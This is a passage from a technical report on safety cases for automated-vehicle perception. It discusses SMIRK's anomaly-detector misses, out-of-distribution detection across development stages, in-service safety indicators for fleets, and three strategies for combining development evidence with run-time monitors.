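The construction worker accounts for 92 per cent of the new misses. The network recognised him almost every time, but the autoencoder often rejected him, probably because none of the three training figures wore similar clothes. All the new misses were within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to brake. The child was missed more often overall, but mostly at more than 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover.

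In this case, a novelty detector rejects a correct prediction, which is dangerous because the car then does not brake. The per-image miss rate may understate the danger, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps treating that object as an anomaly. A single wrong rejection at 40 metres could therefore prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

In an earlier internal test with a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual clothes, the anomaly check added only about 20 misses in nearly 140,000 images. The problem became clear only with a figure whose appearance was new to the autoencoder. A developer who wants credit for a monitor should therefore test it on unfamiliar examples of the things the car must recognise, as well as on unknown objects.

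### What the system tests add, and the gaps

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete SMIRK braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, selected from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked for the shape. Repeating all 38 scenarios with small random changes revealed no new problems.

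These tests show that the components work together, but there are too few of them to establish low failure rates. If the 25 pedestrian scenarios were a random sample, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than 11 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence. On the same assumption, the 13 scenarios with shapes would put the rate of needless braking below 21 per cent. The construction worker's results also show why the system tests cannot replace the larger set of images. He appeared in several of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him every time.

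Borg and colleagues acknowledge several gaps:

- The simulated road contains only what the engineers put there, so there are few examples of things that are not pedestrians. They consider it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.
- The autoencoder is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 metres away.
- When the autoencoder received the whole image, it showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not reject the simple shapes. The final version examines only the area around the detected object.
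- All pedestrians have the same simulated radar signature, and all shapes have another. More realistic signatures might change the results.
- They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, and they state that SMIRK must never run in one.

Even this small system took a two-year project with several organisations. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components, which requires 34 items of evidence and documentation. The data set takes up 185 gigabytes. A road vehicle would need similar work for many more objects, conditions and functions. Its developers would also have to label real images, whereas SMIRK's simulator supplied the labels automatically.

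### Detection at each stage of development

Hodge and colleagues reviewed how out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can support a safety case from the first specification to the released system. They recommend planning the detection from the start, because an alarm is useful only if the rest of the system can respond to it.

| Stage | What developers should do | What it adds to the safety case |
|---|---|---|
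| Specification | Set measurable targets, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, and decide how the system responds to an alarm | A requirement that tests can confirm or refute |
| Data collection | Search for gaps, wrong labels and material from outside the ODD; generate examples near its boundary | Evidence that the data are complete, relevant, accurate and balanced |
| Training and verification | Find conditions in which the network is unreliable, then add data or narrow the ODD; have independent testers check the result | Evidence for deciding whether the software is ready for release |
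| Operation | Monitor single inputs, gradual changes and new scenarios, and record violations of the requirements | Evidence that the assumptions still hold |

A detector can contribute to the safety case even if it is too slow or unreliable to run in the vehicle. For example, Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout unsuitable for most safety-critical run-time uses but acceptable during verification.

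The review also warns against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time can still leave serious hazards, depending on which inputs make up the other 1 per cent. Not every OOD input is dangerous, but a safety case that assumes a particular domain of operation cannot guarantee that the car will handle such inputs correctly.

Several of the other cautions concern evidence that is often missing:

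- Researchers usually measure how unusual inputs affect the machine-learning component, with less attention to what the whole system then does.
- Few publications give a detector's computing time, and even fewer give the worst case, which a safety argument needs. SMIRK's longest observed time was 51.6 milliseconds, but an observed maximum is not a guaranteed limit.
- Incorrect training labels make detectors worse in ways that are hard to predict. A study of 20 detection methods found a clear loss of performance.
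- A specification may leave out part of what the designers intended, so a system can meet every written requirement and still behave unsafely.

Hodge and colleagues assign dozens of techniques to these stages but ran no tests of their own. Their review helps developers decide where a technique could be useful. To learn how much risk it removes, developers have to test it on the particular vehicle, as SMIRK's anomaly check illustrates.

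### Testing the assumptions in service

A safety case depends on assumptions about the road, the perception system and the vehicle's response. An *in-service safety indicator* is a measured quantity with a limit, used to check one of these assumptions. If the measurement exceeds the limit, the developer has evidence that the assumption is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a fleet with the monitor from the earlier calculation drives two million miles (3.2 million km) a week, Waymo's pace in October 2025. If the assumptions hold, the fleet should produce these numbers.

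| Assumption | What to count | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| One corner case per 10,000 km | Confirmed corner cases | About 320 a week |
| Perception fails dangerously in 1% of them | Dangerous perception failures | About 3 a week |
| The monitor catches 90% of these failures | Failures without an alarm | About one every three weeks |

If the monitor catches only 50 per cent of failures, about five will occur without an alarm every three weeks. The developer might set the limit at four such failures, which the fleet would reach by chance in about 2 per cent of three-week periods if the true catch rate were 90 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent of periods if it were 50 per cent. A large fleet could therefore expose a wrong assumption within weeks, while 100 test cars driving day and night would need about five times as long.

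This works only if the developer finds the failures that caused no alarm. Saving a random 1 per cent of driving would capture one such failure about every six years, so the fleet also needs recording triggers that do not rely on the monitor, such as hard braking or reports from the public. The in-service indicator therefore depends on offline detection and misses the failures that offline detection misses.

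Developers also need indicators of whether the car responds safely after it catches a failure. The calculation assumed that it always does, but this may depend on remote staff answering within a certain time. Before congestion became severe during San Francisco's power cut, the length of the queue for remote staff would have shown that this assumption no longer held. A count of alarms would not have been enough, because the cars recognised the dark traffic lights.

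The UN rules make part of this monitoring compulsory. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs lists reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences among the contents of the draft guidance. Authorities can use these reports to compare fleets, but a developer's own indicators should react to failures before they lead to a reportable occurrence.

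Developers also have to decide beforehand what to do when an indicator exceeds its limit. They could reduce speed, exclude certain roads, withdraw a software version or stop the fleet. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan would suit faults introduced by an update, like Waymo's school-bus fault.

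### Three ways to build the argument

Some developers would rely mainly on evidence from development, because they see a monitor as another component that can fail and whose needless interventions create new risks. They would rather restrict the ODD, improve the perception network and test it thoroughly before release. Most of SMIRK's safety case follows this approach, relying on a narrow ODD, detailed data requirements and independent verification. This evidence can be inspected before anyone is exposed to the system.

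This argument fails if vehicles regularly encounter dangerous situations on the road that the tests did not include. A narrow ODD makes such situations rarer but does not rule them out.

Others would rely mainly on the run-time monitor for unknown situations. They agree with Koopman that a vehicle must detect and cope with the unexpected. Dario and colleagues describe monitors as a safeguard beyond offline verification. A monitor can also react the first time a vehicle encounters a new hazard, when retraining would come too late.

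To support the safety case, a run-time monitor has to catch the perception network's actual failures, and the car has to respond safely. Limited test data leave both uncertain. An independent detector also adds computation, false alarms and another component for developers to maintain. If the safety case relies too heavily on a weak monitor, the developer may release a perception network that is not good enough.

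The third strategy combines development evidence, a monitor and in-service indicators. Hodge and colleagues argue that a safety case must show both that the developers built the system properly and that it will continue to operate safely. The UN rules also combine evidence before approval with monitoring afterwards. Supporters expect some assumptions to be wrong and want to find them before they cause serious harm.

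This strategy is the most expensive because it needs everything the other two need, plus data collection, reviewers and a process for restricting the fleet. It also lets some errors surface on public roads, and the first fix may not solve the problem, as happened with Waymo's school-bus correction.

| Strategy | Evidence needed | Main costs | Assumption that would break the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
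| Development evidence | Tests across the ODD, independent verification, and an estimate of the remaining unknown risk | Recording, labelling, simulation, and new tests after each change | The tests represent the dangerous situations on the road |
| Run-time monitor | Catch rate on real perception failures, false-alarm rate, worst-case delay, and safe responses | Computing power, a separate model or sensor, needless interventions, and possible new misses | The monitor catches failures that the network makes, and the car responds in time |
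| Both, with in-service indicators | All of the above, plus limits for each important assumption and independent records of missed failures | The costs of both, plus fleet data, reviewers, and restrictions when an indicator exceeds its limit | The indicators reveal a wrong assumption early enough, and the company acts on it |

Under the third strategy, the credit given to a monitor can also change over time. A developer could assume a catch rate of 50 per cent at release, keep the ODD narrow enough for the risk to be acceptable at that rate, and raise the figure only after the monitor has caught enough independently recorded failures. Five such failures with no misses would support the 50 per cent claim at 95 per cent confidence, while a 90 per cent claim would require 29 with no misses.
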